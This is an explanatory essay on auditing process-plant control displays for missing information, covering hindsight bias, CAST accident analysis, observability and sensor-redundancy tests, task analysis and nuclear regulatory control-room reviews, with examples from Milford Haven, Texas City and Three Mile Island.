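Anyone who reads about the empty vessel today already knows that the valve was shut, so the clue looks plainer than it did to the operators. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), first published in 1975, describes three experiments on this effect. In the first, people read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. People who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent, compared with about 57 percent among those told that the British had won. Being told that an outcome had occurred raised people's estimates of its probability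 even when the report was false.

The other two experiments are closer to what an investigator does. People who knew the outcome tried to answer as they would have without knowing it, and then as other people who didn't know it had answered. In both cases they overestimated how much they or the others would have foreseen.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts, one successful and two failed. One of the failures, from 2025, led its authors to conclude that the original experiment has low replicability. The successful attempt, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to set aside an outcome they know. Investigators try to do the same, so they have good reason to take the bias seriously, although the size of the effect in Fischhoff's first experiment is less certain.

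Dekker describes how hindsight shapes real investigations, mainly using the example of an American Airlines flight that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The official report attributed the crew's errors partly to haste, citing remarks from over half an hour of cockpit conversation. Dekker objects that the pilots had particular reasons for each remark when they made it, and that an investigator who looks for haste will find it. He also criticises investigators who trace an accident back through a series of wrong choices, because the people involved may not have seen that there was a choice to make.

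Dekker's criticism of lists of missed cues matters most for an audit of displays. Boeing listed the instruments that would have shown the Cali crew that their aircraft was turning off course. The list began with a map display "if selected", and included a bearing that the crew "may have" had, depending on how they had tuned a radio. Dekker argues that data can be physically available without being noticeable to people who are busy with something else. At Milford Haven, the level in the next vessel was available for four hours, but this does not establish that a crew in the middle of a plant upset would have compared it with the valve.

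Hindsight bias is so common among investigators that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Assignments and Class Project* includes an exercise in which students must find at least two instances of it in a report on a tank overflow.

Hindsight can lead to unfair judgments of designers as much as of operators. After an accident, the auditor knows which of several thousand quantities mattered and can easily say that it belonged on the main screen, but the designer had to choose what to show there before anyone knew which one would matter.

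### From "not shown" to "caused"

Investigators mostly reconstruct incidents that ended badly, which makes it hard to tell how dangerous an omission is. Suppose that nine in ten refineries with a serious overflow had no balance display. If nine in ten refineries without an overflow also had none, the comparison would give no evidence that the omission contributes to overflows. Accident files contain only the first figure. Dekker makes a similar point about broken procedures, which investigators nearly always find after an accident but which are also common when nothing goes wrong.

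Lost records add to the difficulty because they are rarely lost at random. An alarm journal often has a fixed length and replaces its oldest entries, so a flood of alarms can erase the record of how the flood began. Investigators then depend more on interviews with people who have since learned the outcome. (The same problem would arise in an AI incident if nobody had stored the model's inputs.)

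Even perfect records can show only that a reading was missing from the interface. To conclude that the omission caused the accident, an investigator also has to argue that the operators would have looked at the reading, believed it and acted on it in time. At Milford Haven, contradictory readings were available in the system for hours, so the operators might not have read a balance on another page either.

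Several other changes might have prevented the explosion. Years earlier, the refinery had replaced the flare drum's fast automatic pump-out with a slower system that recovered more of the hydrocarbons, and the Joint Research Centre notes that no recorded safety assessment of this change was available. The outlet pipe was known to be corroded. The displays are only one of the six root causes Marsh lists. *The Field Guide* (Dekker, 2017) describes accidents in general as the result of several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient".

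An audit doesn't have to settle what caused the accident, however. Dekker accepts that asking what could have prevented an accident is a useful way to look for countermeasures, but he objects to using the answer to explain why people acted as they did. An auditor can therefore recommend a balance display because it would give future crews a better chance, without claiming that it would have prevented the accident at Milford Haven.

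### Guarding against hindsight

It is safer to involve somebody who doesn't know the outcome than to rely on the usual advice, which is to judge each decision only by what people could have known at the time. Fischhoff's participants tried to do this and couldn't. The auditor can give a colleague the screens and logs up to ten o'clock, without the name of the plant, and ask what is happening and what they would want to know next. If the colleague asks how much liquid is leaving the debutaniser, the auditor has evidence of an omission that doesn't depend on knowing about the explosion. This works badly for famous accidents, which most people in the industry will recognise.

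Dekker's own remedy is to ask why an action made sense to the person who took it. He relies on the principle of *local rationality*, that people do what is reasonable given their knowledge, goals and limited attention. The Milford Haven operators saw an open valve on a morning when power dips had disturbed the whole site, and they may have taken the empty reading for another faulty instrument. But an investigator can think of a good reason for almost any action, so such an explanation is only a guess until a log or an interview supports it. Dekker recognises this danger and wants investigators to record how they got from the evidence to their conclusions, so that others can check.

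A simulator allows a more direct test, in which the experimenter gives new crews the same screens and the same stuck valve and sees whether they find it. If they miss it too, lack of skill is a less plausible explanation for the original crew's failure. Such studies tend to be small, which limits what they can prove. Suppose six crews try the scenario and all miss the valve. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is p⁶, which is below 5 percent for any p under about 0.61. The result therefore only supports the claim that at least three crews in five would miss the valve. To find out whether a balance display helps, the experimenter also needs to test crews who have one. Crews in a simulator also expect trouble, which may make them more suspicious than they would be during a normal shift.

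Near misses help with the selection problem because they include crews who recovered. The auditor can ask these crews how they noticed the problem. Sometimes they heard a strange noise, or a colleague happened to walk past the vessel. If a crew can learn about a critical variable only by luck, the interface has an omission, even though the incident did no harm.

People have to report near misses before anyone can study them, and the reports have to reach someone who can act. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) discusses organisations that had warning incidents before a disaster but no effective system for learning from them, so people recognised the warnings only afterwards. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse fits this pattern, because its lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

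### What feedback did each controller lack?

Managers and regulators, like operators, can act on incomplete information. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method of accident analysis presented in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). CAST treats an accident as a failure of control. A *controller* is anyone or anything that directs part of the system and receives feedback about it, including automatic controls, operators, managers and regulators.

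The analyst first draws a diagram of who controls what. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, the analyst then records each controller's responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context in which it acted, and the flaws in its *process model*, meaning its picture of the system's state. If the picture was wrong, the analyst asks what feedback was missing, late or false. Here is how part of the analysis might look for Milford Haven:

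| Controller | Unsafe action | Flaw in its picture | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operators | Kept the cracker running during the upset | Liquid was leaving the debutaniser | The valve's true position; a balance of inflow and outflow |
| Engineers who changed the flare drum's pump-out | Reduced the rate at which the drum could empty | The slower system could cope with any upset | A hazard study of the change |
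| Maintenance managers | Left a defective valve and faulty instruments in service | The equipment was reliable enough | Regular tests of the safety-critical loops |

The flaws in this table are inferences from the published findings, and a full analysis would check them in interviews. Only the operators' row is about a screen. An analyst who searched only the control room would have missed that, years before the storm, the engineers also lacked information they needed.

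The MIT notes warn against "root cause seduction", the belief that an accident has one underlying cause, because it gives people an illusion of control and leads them to fix symptoms. An auditor who only adds the missing valve indicator has arguably fixed a symptom. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions that no longer cover all the causes of accidents.

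Leveson is arguing for her own method, CAST, which has some of the same weaknesses as other reconstructions. The analyst knows the outcome, chooses which controllers to include, and has to guess at what some of them believed. CAST can identify feedback that a controller lacked, but it can't show whether the controller would have used it. It also needs an accident or a near miss to start from, whereas analysts can use her related method, STPA, to look for missing feedback before anything has gone wrong.

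## Whether a missing quantity can be worked out from what is shown

Reconstruction starts from an incident, but an auditor can also start with only a flow diagram and a list of sensors. The diagram gives the balances that the flows and levels must obey. The auditor can use these balances to determine whether the existing readings are enough to calculate a quantity that isn't measured directly.

### The observability test

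A system is *observable* if its measurements over some period, together with its known inputs, leave only one possibility for its hidden state. For a linear system, engineers write

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

where x is the state (a list of n numbers, such as the levels in n tanks), u is the list of known inputs and y is the list of readings. The matrix A holds the effect of each state variable on the rates of change, B does the same for the inputs, and C links the state to the sensors.

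One set of readings gives the equations y = Cx. The rate at which the readings change, after subtracting the effect of the inputs, gives more equations, with CA in place of C. The rate of change of that rate gives CA², and so on. Aguirre, Portes and Letellier (2018), in *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability*, describe the standard test, which is due to Rudolf Kalman. It stacks these rows into one matrix:

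O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

The system is observable if O has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent. There are then as many independent equations as unknowns.

Take two tanks in series, each with a floor area of 20 square metres. Liquid enters tank 1 at q₁ cubic metres an hour, passes to tank 2 at q₂ and leaves at q₃, so the levels h₁ and h₂ obey

20 dh₁/dt = q₁ − q₂
20 dh₂/dt = q₂ − q₃

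Suppose q₁ is known and the tanks drain by gravity, with q₂ approximately 10h₁ and q₃ approximately 10h₂. If only tank 2 has a gauge, C is [0 1] and CA is [0.5 −0.5]. These rows are independent, so a computer can work out h₁ from how fast tank 2 is filling. If only tank 1 has a gauge, the rows are [1 0] and [−0.5 0]. The second is a multiple of the first, so the test fails, because the level in tank 2 does not affect tank 1. If pumps set the flows regardless of level, A is zero and each tank needs its own gauge.

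Even when a system passes the test, the estimate may be too inaccurate or too late to use. Suppose tank 2's gauge can be off by up to a centimetre and the computer compares readings a minute apart. In the worst case, its estimate of q₂ is wrong by 24 cubic metres an hour and its estimate of h₁ by 2.4 metres. Readings an hour apart would reduce the error in h₁ to 4 centimetres, but the tank might have overflowed by then.

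### An unknown inflow

If the flows are known, an operator can work out a tank's unknown level by dipping the tank once and then tracking the flows in and out. An unknown inflow can change at any moment, so a measurement from an hour ago may be useless.

Engineers can add the unknown signal to the list of state variables, as *Robust Distributed Observers for Simultaneous State and Fault Estimation over Sensor Networks* does with unknown faults. They must then assume how the signal behaves, and the simplest assumption is that the inflow is constant, or dq₁/dt = 0. With a working level gauge and a known outflow, the system then passes the rank test, because the inflow can be calculated from the outflow and the rate at which the level rises. But when the inflow changes, as it did at Buncefield, the estimate lags by the time the computer needs to average out the gauge's errors.

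### Taking sensors away

Now suppose pumps set the flows at 60, 40 and 30 cubic metres an hour. The level rises one metre an hour in tank 1 and half a metre an hour in tank 2. There are five sensors (three flow meters and two level gauges) and two balances, so some of the sensors can be removed.

| Sensors removed | What the rest still give |
|---|---|
| Meter on q₂ | q₂, from either tank's balance |
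| Meters on q₁ and q₃ | Both flows, from q₂ and the levels |
| All three flow meters | Only the differences between flows |
| Gauge on tank 1 | How fast h₁ is rising, but h₁ itself only from a known starting level |
| Gauge on tank 1 and meter on q₁ | Neither h₁ nor q₁ |

Losing both the gauge on tank 1 and the meter on q₁ is the most dangerous of these cases, because the three remaining readings remain consistent with each other no matter how fast tank 1 fills.

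A gauge at the top of its range has much the same effect as a missing one. Its reading no longer depends on the level, so its entry in C becomes zero, although the screen still shows a number. The operator still knows that the liquid is at or above the upper tapping. If somebody noted when the reading reached 100 percent, the operator can also estimate the level by adding up q₁ − q₂ from that time, but only if q₁ is metered.

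Aguirre and colleagues describe a similar effect in nonlinear systems, which can be observable in most conditions but not in others. An auditor who runs the test only at normal levels will therefore pass a display that fails when the tank is overfull.

### How a spare reading exposes a faulty one

With all five sensors in place, the two balances are free to serve as checks:

e₁ = q₁ − q₂ − 20 dh₁/dt
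e₂ = q₂ − q₃ − 20 dh₂/dt

Both e₁ and e₂ should be close to zero. If the meter on q₂ reads 30 instead of 40, e₁ becomes 10 and e₂ becomes −10. Only q₂ appears in both balances, so its meter is probably at fault. If the meter on q₁ reads 70 instead of 60, e₁ becomes 10 and e₂ stays at zero. The fault could then be in that meter or in tank 1's gauge, but a leak of 10 cubic metres an hour from tank 1 would give the same values.

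Real readings never balance exactly, so *gross-error detection* uses statistical tests to find errors too large to be random. If each of the three terms in e₁ has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cubic metre an hour, the standard deviation of e₁ is √3, or about 1.7. An alarm set at two standard deviations and checked every minute would give about 65 false alarms a day. Setting it at three would reduce this to about four, but each check would then have about a three-in-four chance of missing a leak of 4 cubic metres an hour.

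A related technique, *data reconciliation*, adjusts all the readings by the smallest amounts that make the balances hold. *Online Data Reconciliation for Process Control* describes a chemical plant that built it into its automatic controls, partly so that redundant measurements could back up failed instruments. But reconciliation can spread one instrument's error across the others. If q₂ reads 30 in the example and all the terms are equally accurate, a least-squares adjustment changes the three flows to 57.5, 35 and 27.5, and the rates at which the tanks gain liquid from 20 and 10 to 22.5 and 7.5. These five values balance, but all of them are wrong. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) recommends finding and removing gross errors to get a valid reconciliation.

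### Sorting the variables of a whole plant

Process engineers classify the variables in a plant with hundreds of streams using a scheme that goes back to Václavek's work in the 1960s. An unmeasured variable is observable if the balances and the readings determine it, and unobservable otherwise. A measured variable is redundant if it would still be observable without its own sensor. If a measurement isn't redundant, engineers can't use the balances to detect a fault in it.

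A computer can identify which unmeasured flows can be calculated from a drawing of the plant, before the plant has produced any data. It treats each unit as a point, each stream as a line between points, and the outside world as one more point. If some unmeasured streams form a closed loop, their flows are unobservable, meaning they can't be calculated from the meters, because liquid could circulate round the loop at any rate without changing any meter's reading. *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (2015) gives an example in which meters on three of a plant's six streams are enough to calculate the other three. But only two of the meters are redundant, meaning their readings can also be calculated from the other meters, so a fault in the third would go undetected.

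Kretsovalis and Mah (1987), in *Observability and redundancy classification in multicomponent process networks*, derived rules for streams with several components. Villez, Vanrolleghem and Corominas (2013), in *Structural observability and redundancy classification for sensor networks in wastewater systems*, applied these rules to a simulated treatment plant with 12 streams. When they assumed no solids accumulated anywhere, they could determine the solids concentration in every stream, and all three solids sensors were redundant. When they allowed solids to accumulate in the reactor and the settler, four of the concentrations could no longer be determined and none of the sensors was redundant.

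The sensors were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the steady-state assumption. That assumption is least realistic during startup, when vessels are filling, so an audit that relies on it may approve the displays for routine running and miss what they lack during startup.

### Where to put the sensors

Engineers can also use the method in reverse, to choose sensors. Ali and Narasimhan (1993), in *Sensor Network Design for Maximizing Reliability of Linear-Processes*, accounted for sensor failure. If each sensor has a 0.9 probability of working, a flow measured directly is available with a probability of 0.9, but a flow calculated from two sensors is available with a probability of only 0.81. Their method places the sensors so that the least reliable estimate is as reliable as possible.

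Bagajewicz and Sánchez (2000), in *Cost-optimal design of reliable sensor networks*, objected that this approach treats every flow as equally important and considers cost only through the number of sensors. In their ammonia-plant example, covering all eight flows took three sensors and $5,200, while covering only three key flows took two sensors and $3,000. Prakash, Bhushan and colleagues (2020), in *Sensor network design based on system-wide reliability criteria. Part I*, replaced the weakest-link measure with one that covers the whole system. For a safety audit, the weakest-link measure still seems better, provided the list contains only critical variables, because one missing level reading can be enough to cause an overflow.

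Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 30 possible sensors there are about a billion. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013), in *Observability of complex systems*, proposed a shortcut that needs only a diagram of which variables affect which:

1. Draw an arrow from one variable to another if the second appears in the equation for the first one's rate of change.
2. Group together the variables that can all reach each other along the arrows.
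3. Put at least one sensor in each group that has no arrow coming in from outside.

In the gravity-fed example, the equation for h₂ contains h₁, so the arrow runs from h₂ to h₁ and tank 2 needs the gauge. The rank test gave the same answer. For a model of human metabolism with 2,763 substances, the method called for 293 sensors.

Liu and colleagues proved that these sensors are necessary, but it is less certain that they are sufficient. In 1,000 randomly generated reaction systems, the rank test confirmed that they were, except where some reactions were isolated from the rest. But in the researchers' own simulations, linear networks needed noticeably more sensors than the shortcut predicted. The shortcut can predict too few when, for example, two identical tanks drain into a third. It predicts that only the third tank needs a gauge, but from that gauge an operator can work out only the sum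 of the other two levels, not whether one tank is nearly empty and the other about to overflow.

Aguirre and colleagues say later work showed that the method underestimates the number of sensors. They also object that it can't rank the variables within a group. In a standard three-variable test system, it accepts any of the three, although one scores about 20 times higher than another on an index of observability. Leitold, Vathy-Fogarassy and Abonyi (2017), in *Controllability and observability in complex networks*, found that most users of such methods analysed a system's physical layout without its dynamics, and that adding the dynamics changed the number of sensors required. *Observability of Complex Systems: Finding the Gap* supports the claim that the sensors are necessary. It reports that each of 100 random sets of 50 sensors on a 100-variable model of cell signalling left gaps, always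 at variables that affected nothing else and had no sensor of their own.

An auditor can therefore trust the shortcut when it finds a gap, but if it finds none, the auditor still needs to run the rank test and a check with realistic measurement errors.

### What a computer can work out and an operator can't

Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems*, apply the test to the display by letting C describe what the user sees. In one example, a robot must stay above a minimum speed. A display of its position passes because speed is the rate of change of position, but a display of its acceleration alone fails because the user can't tell what speed the robot started from.

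Their test assumes that users can work out rates of change and combine readings, and that the designer has presented the information well. An operator with q₁ on one page and q₂ on another has to remember the first flow while looking for the second, subtract, divide by the floor area and add the result to an earlier level, which may date from the previous shift. The operator has to repeat this whenever the flows change. The feed and product flows at Texas City in 2005 were also on separate pages, so the people on duty effectively lacked a quantity that a computer could have calculated in a moment.

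It makes sense to run the test twice, once with every signal that reaches the control system and once with only the readings on the page the operator will have open. If a quantity fails the first time, the plant probably needs another sensor. If it passes the first time and fails the second, the display needs changing. Even if it passes both times, the auditor should time an operator doing the calculation.

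### What the test takes for granted

The mathematics doesn't determine which variables matter, so Vinod and colleagues have to specify the task before they can test a display, and Bagajewicz and Sánchez have to name the key flows. A plant can fail the full test because of something nobody needs to know about, such as a tank of rainwater.

The test also assumes the model of the plant is right. Engineers can write balances for a tank fairly easily (nobody has comparable equations for what an AI model produces), but they usually rely on drawings, which may be out of date. If a drawing leaves out a bypass, the test may indicate that a flow can be calculated, and the computer will then calculate it wrongly. Knowing the layout isn't always enough. Liu pointed out in an interview, *Through a sensor, clearly* (2013), that building an observer, the program that reconstructs the hidden state, requires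 the system's parameters. For the gravity-fed tanks, the parameter is how much liquid flows for each metre of level, which changes if somebody partly closes a valve.

Spare readings give some protection against a wrong model, because an unrecorded pipe upsets the balance just as a faulty meter does. If the imbalance remains after a technician has recalibrated the meters, someone should walk along the pipes and compare them with the drawing.

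## Finding omissions by task analysis

Engineers can calculate whether a set of readings determines a quantity, but someone first has to decide which quantities matter, usually by task analysis. The analyst breaks a job into steps and records what each step requires the person to know, decide and do. The items of information in this record are called *information requirements*. The analyst then compares them with a list of what the interface provides. A critical variable that the person needs but the interface doesn't provide is an omission.

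The analyst has to compare the range, precision and timing of the variables on the two lists as well as their names, because a gauge may show the right quantity over too narrow a range.

### Breaking a job into steps

The British psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan developed *hierarchical task analysis* in the 1960s to help design training. The analyst starts with the goal of the job, splits it into smaller goals, and splits those again where necessary. Each split has a *plan* that gives the order of the steps and the conditions for starting or stopping them.

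Take the startup of a distillation tower, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The lighter parts rise as vapour and the heavier liquid collects at the bottom. Suppose the tower is 40 metres tall, has a floor area of 10 square metres and takes in 100 cubic metres of feed an hour. To reach steady running without overfilling the tower, the operator has to:

1. Fill the bottom of the tower to a working level of 1.5 metres.
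2. Heat the liquid.
3. Open the outlets and match the outflow to the inflow.
4. Stop the feed if the tower is overfilling.

The plan is to do step 1, then steps 2 and 3 together, and to go to step 4 whenever liquid keeps building up and the operator can't find out why.

Plans deserve as much attention as steps, because the operator has to find out whether each condition in a plan is met. Here the operator must know when the level reaches 1.5 metres and whether liquid is building up. An analyst who copied out only the four steps might overlook the need to know about the build-up.

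Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop splitting a step when the probability of an error in it, multiplied by the cost of that error, is acceptably small. If operators get step 3 badly wrong once in 1,000 startups and the resulting accident costs $100 million, the expected cost is $100,000 per startup, so the step needs splitting further. But the rule relies on the analyst's estimate of the probability, which could be too low for a step like matching two flows that looks easy on paper. In an audit of displays, it is safer to keep splitting until every step names a quantity that the operator reads or works out. Step 3 then becomes reading the feed flow, reading each flow that leaves the tower, subtracting, and adjusting a valve.

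### The information-requirement table

The analyst next writes a row for each information requirement. Suppose the tower's level transmitter covers the lowest three metres and, as at Texas City, the feed and the products are on separate pages. Part of the table might look like this:

| Step | Quantity needed | Range and precision | How often, and when | Compared with | What the screens give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
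| 1. Fill the bottom | Liquid level | 0 to 3 m, within 0.1 m | Every minute while filling | Working level, 1.5 m | Level reading, 0 to 3 m |
| 2. Heat the liquid | Rate of temperature rise | 0 to 100°C an hour, within 5 | Every five minutes while heating | Maximum rate the tower can stand | Temperature, with a trend chart |
| 3. Balance the flows | Net inflow (feed minus everything leaving) | −100 to +100 m³ an hour, within 5 | Every five minutes once the tower is at its working level | Zero | Feed on one page, products on another, no difference |
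| 4. Stop the feed | Liquid level | 0 to 40 m, within 1 m | Every five minutes while feed is on | Top of the tower | Level reading, 0 to 3 m |

The third row shows that the balance is missing from the display. The fourth shows that the same level reading can be adequate for one step and useless for another. Filling the gap in the fourth row requires a new transmitter, but the control system can already calculate the net inflow needed for the third.

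The numbers in the third row come from the task. An unnoticed imbalance of 5 cubic metres an hour raises the level by half a metre an hour, or 12 metres during a 24-hour startup, which a 40-metre tower has room for. The existing meters are precise enough, since their 2 percent accuracy gives the imbalance to within 4 cubic metres an hour. With the outlets shut, the level climbs 10 metres an hour and reaches the top less than four hours after passing the working level. If the crew needs half an hour to find the cause and cut the feed, they have to notice the problem within about three hours and twenty minutes. Having an operator work out the figure once a shift is too infrequent to meet this deadline, but refreshing it every five minutes is easily enough.

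An analyst who writes separate rows for the feed flow and the product flow can still miss the balance between them, because both flows are on the screens and so both rows pass. The "compared with" column guards against this, because the correct entry for the feed flow is the product flow, which is on another page. A reviewer should therefore treat any row with a blank in that column as unfinished.

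The timing column would have revealed an omission at Chernobyl. The procedures set a minimum for the reactivity margin, so even an analyst who relied entirely on them would have written a row for it. The computer was far too slow to provide the margin by the deadline in that row.

### The nuclear regulator's version

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has developed this comparison into a procedure for companies that want to build or modify a reactor. Its staff review the companies' work using the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), a guidance document that is not legally binding. The third revision, from November 2012, was still current in 2026.

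A company first chooses tasks to analyse, which have to cover every operating mode, including startup, low power, shutdown and severe accidents. The NRC also wants the company to include every action that its risk analysis identifies as important to safety, as well as new tasks, tasks that leave little time, and noticing that an automatic system has failed and taking over from it.

The company then writes a detailed account of what people do in each task and derives the requirements from it. The information requirements include the units, precision and accuracy of each quantity, and the feedback that shows whether an action worked. The analyst also records whether each decision is relative, absolute or probabilistic. Balancing two flows is a relative decision, so recording the decision type gives the analyst a second chance to notice that the operator needs a comparison.

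The analyst must also record how tasks relate to each other, including which ones people do at the same time. On the *Deepwater Horizon*, for example, an analyst who examined the displacement of the mud separately from the crew's other jobs would have concluded that the crew could make the flow comparison.

For actions important to safety, the company has to compare the time available with the time required. It calculates the time available from the plant's response to the accident, and estimates the time required from individual actions such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking a valve. It can count only displays and controls that would still work in that accident.

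The second list is an inventory of the interface. For each item, the company records a name or code, the plant system and tasks it belongs to, the quantity shown, its units, accuracy, precision and speed of response, and the page or panel where it appears. The inventory also covers menus and other ways of finding a page, and includes photographs or copies of the screens.

Someone also has to check the inventory against the current interface. An inventory copied from Boeing's specification for the 737 MAX, for example, would have included an alert that couldn't appear on most of the aircraft.

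The NRC calls the comparison of the two lists *task support verification*. The company records a *human engineering discrepancy*, a mismatch between the interface and what operators need from it, when a necessary display or control is unavailable, when it exists but doesn't suit the task (its range is too short, for example), or when a display or control serves no task.

Unnecessary displays add clutter, but the company has to confirm that a display is unnecessary before removing it. A gauge that matches no task may belong to a task outside the review, or the analyst may have overlooked the need for it. Reviewing the unmatched gauges with an experienced operator is therefore an easy way to find gaps in the first list.

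The Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona planned to replace all the control boards in its radioactive liquid waste control room with digital screens. In *Prototype Design, Analysis, and Results for a Liquid Radiological Waste Control Room*, Kovesdi, Hill and colleagues (2017) asked operators to write out a typical procedure, then diagrammed its sequence of operations to account for every interaction and piece of equipment. Operators had been entering controlled areas to get some of the information, so an inventory of the old boards alone would have left it out. After a trial startup of the plant's evaporator on the prototype, operators also pointed out a trend display that contradicted the flow reading beside it.

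Some designers rely on complying with standards instead of analysing the tasks. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, criticised this tendency in its assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design proposed for Britain. A page for the distillation tower could follow every rule about colours, labels and text size and still not show the net inflow.

### Deciding which discrepancies to fix

The NRC doesn't expect companies to correct every discrepancy. Companies should correct those with direct safety consequences, such as one that could lead a crew to break an operating limit, and those with a less severe effect on safety unless they can justify not doing so. A third group affects the plant's output or its staff's efficiency, and may include missing information for tasks that protect the owner's investment. A company can defend an existing display with research, current practice or a study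 of the trade-offs, but it has to write down its reasons.

Ranking discrepancies one at a time can hide a serious problem. On the tower, an engineer might excuse the level transmitter's short range because the operator can check the flows, then excuse the separate flow pages because the operator has a level reading. Each excuse depends on the other display being adequate. The NRC therefore asks companies to analyze the combined effect of several discrepancies on the same task or system, and to treat a cluster as a possible sign of a wider fault, for instance by checking all the labels after finding several wrong ones.

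After designing a correction, the company normally repeats the check that found the discrepancy and makes sure the change hasn't created a new one. For the missing balance, it returns to the third row of the table and checks the new display's range, precision and timing. A display that shows net inflow only up to 20 cubic metres an hour would fail the range check.

### The control-room reviews of the 1980s

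Task analysis was used on its largest scale in the United States after the accident at Three Mile Island, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered a review of the control room at every nuclear plant. In July 1980 the Essex Corporation wrote a draft guide for the NRC that covered the room's layout and the adequacy of the information in it. The NRC sent the formal requirement to every company operating or building a plant on 17 December 1982. According to *Nuclear power plant control room design modifications* (1987), the companies had to identify, evaluate and resolve their human engineering discrepancies. The purpose was to help operators prevent accidents or cope with them by improving the information they received, as the NRC's *Control Room Design* also explains.

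The Cooper plant in Nebraska sent the NRC a summary of its control room design review. The reviewers surveyed the control room, analysed functions and tasks, studied the plant's operating experience and assessed the discrepancies they found. They marked discrepancies with fairly simple remedies for "enhancement" and dealt with the others separately. The NRC's *Evaluation Criteria for Detailed Control Room Design Reviews* gave the regulator's staff a common basis for judging such reports and gave companies an acceptable way to assess discrepancies.

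*Human factors research needs based on a review of twenty-five DCRDR reports* (Seminara and Parris, 1988) examined 4,345 discrepancies that reviewers had recorded in 25 of the reports, or about 174 per report. The electric power industry's research institute sponsored the study.

The 4,345 discrepancies can't all be counted as omissions, because Seminara and Parris sorted them under the headings of NUREG-0700, the regulator's guidelines for control-room design, which cover confusing labels as well as missing gauges. It is unclear how many concerned missing information, although that figure would be the best evidence of how well the method finds omissions. The companies also judged the significance of their own discrepancies, and they would have to pay for the repairs.

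NRC staff had evaluated the reviews at all but about 25 plants by the end of fiscal year 1986, but corrections took longer. When plants had carried out about 99 percent of all the requirements that followed Three Mile Island, the staff told the commissioners that 180 items remained open. Control-room reviews accounted for 64 of them, more than any other subject, and a new display of the plant's main safety readings for another 47. Only 26 of the 114 licensed facilities had met every requirement. An open item could be a single unfinished correction, so a control room with one was not necessarily unsafe.

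The reviews show that a whole industry can apply the method, and that control rooms designed without it have many mismatches. They are much weaker evidence that fixing the mismatches prevents accidents. Every plant had to do a review, so there was no comparison group. Changes to training and emergency procedures in the same period could also have improved the crews' performance.

The reviews were also limited in scope. According to NRC's *Task HF5*, the regulator's earlier work on interfaces had covered only the control room and the remote shutdown panel, from which a crew can shut down the reactor if it has to leave the control room. It hadn't covered the panels elsewhere in the plant where operators start pumps or open valves. Those panels can also lack a reading that operators need, or they may have the only display of it, where the control room crew can't see it.

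### A list that doesn't wait for the analyst

Each review depended on the reviewers' skill. A regulator can reduce that dependence by specifying in advance what every plant must show. Regulatory Guide 1.97 (1980), which sorts accident information into five types, did this for American reactors.

The guide lists the variables for every type except Type A, which each plant works out from its own manual actions. Type B variables show whether basic safety functions, such as cooling the core, are working. Type C variables show whether the barriers to radioactivity are holding, Type D variables cover the individual safety systems, and Type E variables track any release. The guide also grades the instruments. For the top grade, it recommends duplicate instruments, standby power and a continuous display, which saves the operator from searching for the reading.

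The list has an advantage over task analysis because writing it didn't require predicting the sequence of events in an accident. Whatever the cause, it is useful for an operator to see whether the core is cooled. The list does depend on the type of plant, however. It suited light-water reactors, which resemble one another, but it would be hard to write one for refineries, where neighbouring units can do quite different jobs.

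Identifying Type A variables still requires a task analysis, so the two methods complement each other. The standard that the guide now endorses replaces the fixed list of variables with criteria for choosing them, which has returned more of the work to the analyst.

### Tasks that nobody foresaw

The main weakness of task analysis is that it finds only the variables needed for foreseen tasks. If the written procedure is wrong, the table built from it will be wrong too. At Three Mile Island, an analyst working from the operators' training would have written a row for the pressurizer level, which the panel showed, but not for the water level in the reactor vessel.

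*Cognitive Task Analysis*, a research letter by Roth, O'Hara and colleagues for the U.S. regulator, makes a similar criticism of the traditional methods. Many of the plant analyses after Three Mile Island used *operational sequence analysis*, which lists operations in order and links each to the information, decisions, actions and communications it involves. This works well for planned jobs, such as switching a system from one valve arrangement to another, but less well for abnormal events that neither the designers nor the operators have met before, which may be the most dangerous.

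The letter lists three other limits. Traditional methods concentrate on visible actions, although operators of automated plants spend more of their time monitoring and deciding. They tend to describe the job as designers, trainers and procedure writers think people should do it. They also don't explain what makes a situation difficult, beyond simple matters such as lack of time. The researchers expect the focus on visible actions to matter more in new reactors, where a smaller staff may run several highly automated units.

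An analysis of the distillation tower is weak if it says only that the operator "decides whether the tower is overfilling". It should also record which readings an experienced operator uses, what could make them misleading, and whether the operator has a shortcut that no procedure mentions. *Cognitive task analysis* is a group of methods for finding this out, mostly through interviews and observation. Roth and colleagues present it as a complement to traditional task analysis and include an example of the informal strategies that nuclear operators have developed for monitoring their control boards.

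One way for analysts to look beyond the normal procedure is to include abnormal scenarios. The NRC warns companies against choosing too many that end well, are easy to run on a simulator, or are "textbook" accidents that fit the procedures. For the tower, an analyst could add a stuck outlet valve and a level reading that falls while the real level rises. Such scenarios reveal requirements that never arise in a smooth startup, but someone still has to think of each scenario.

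Adding the actions that a plant's risk analysis identifies as important has a similar limit, because a risk analysis contains only the failures that its analysts included. But adding them does make the choice of actions less dependent on the procedure writers. An action that operators almost never perform may get little space in the procedures but rank high in the risk analysis, because so much depends on it when it is needed.

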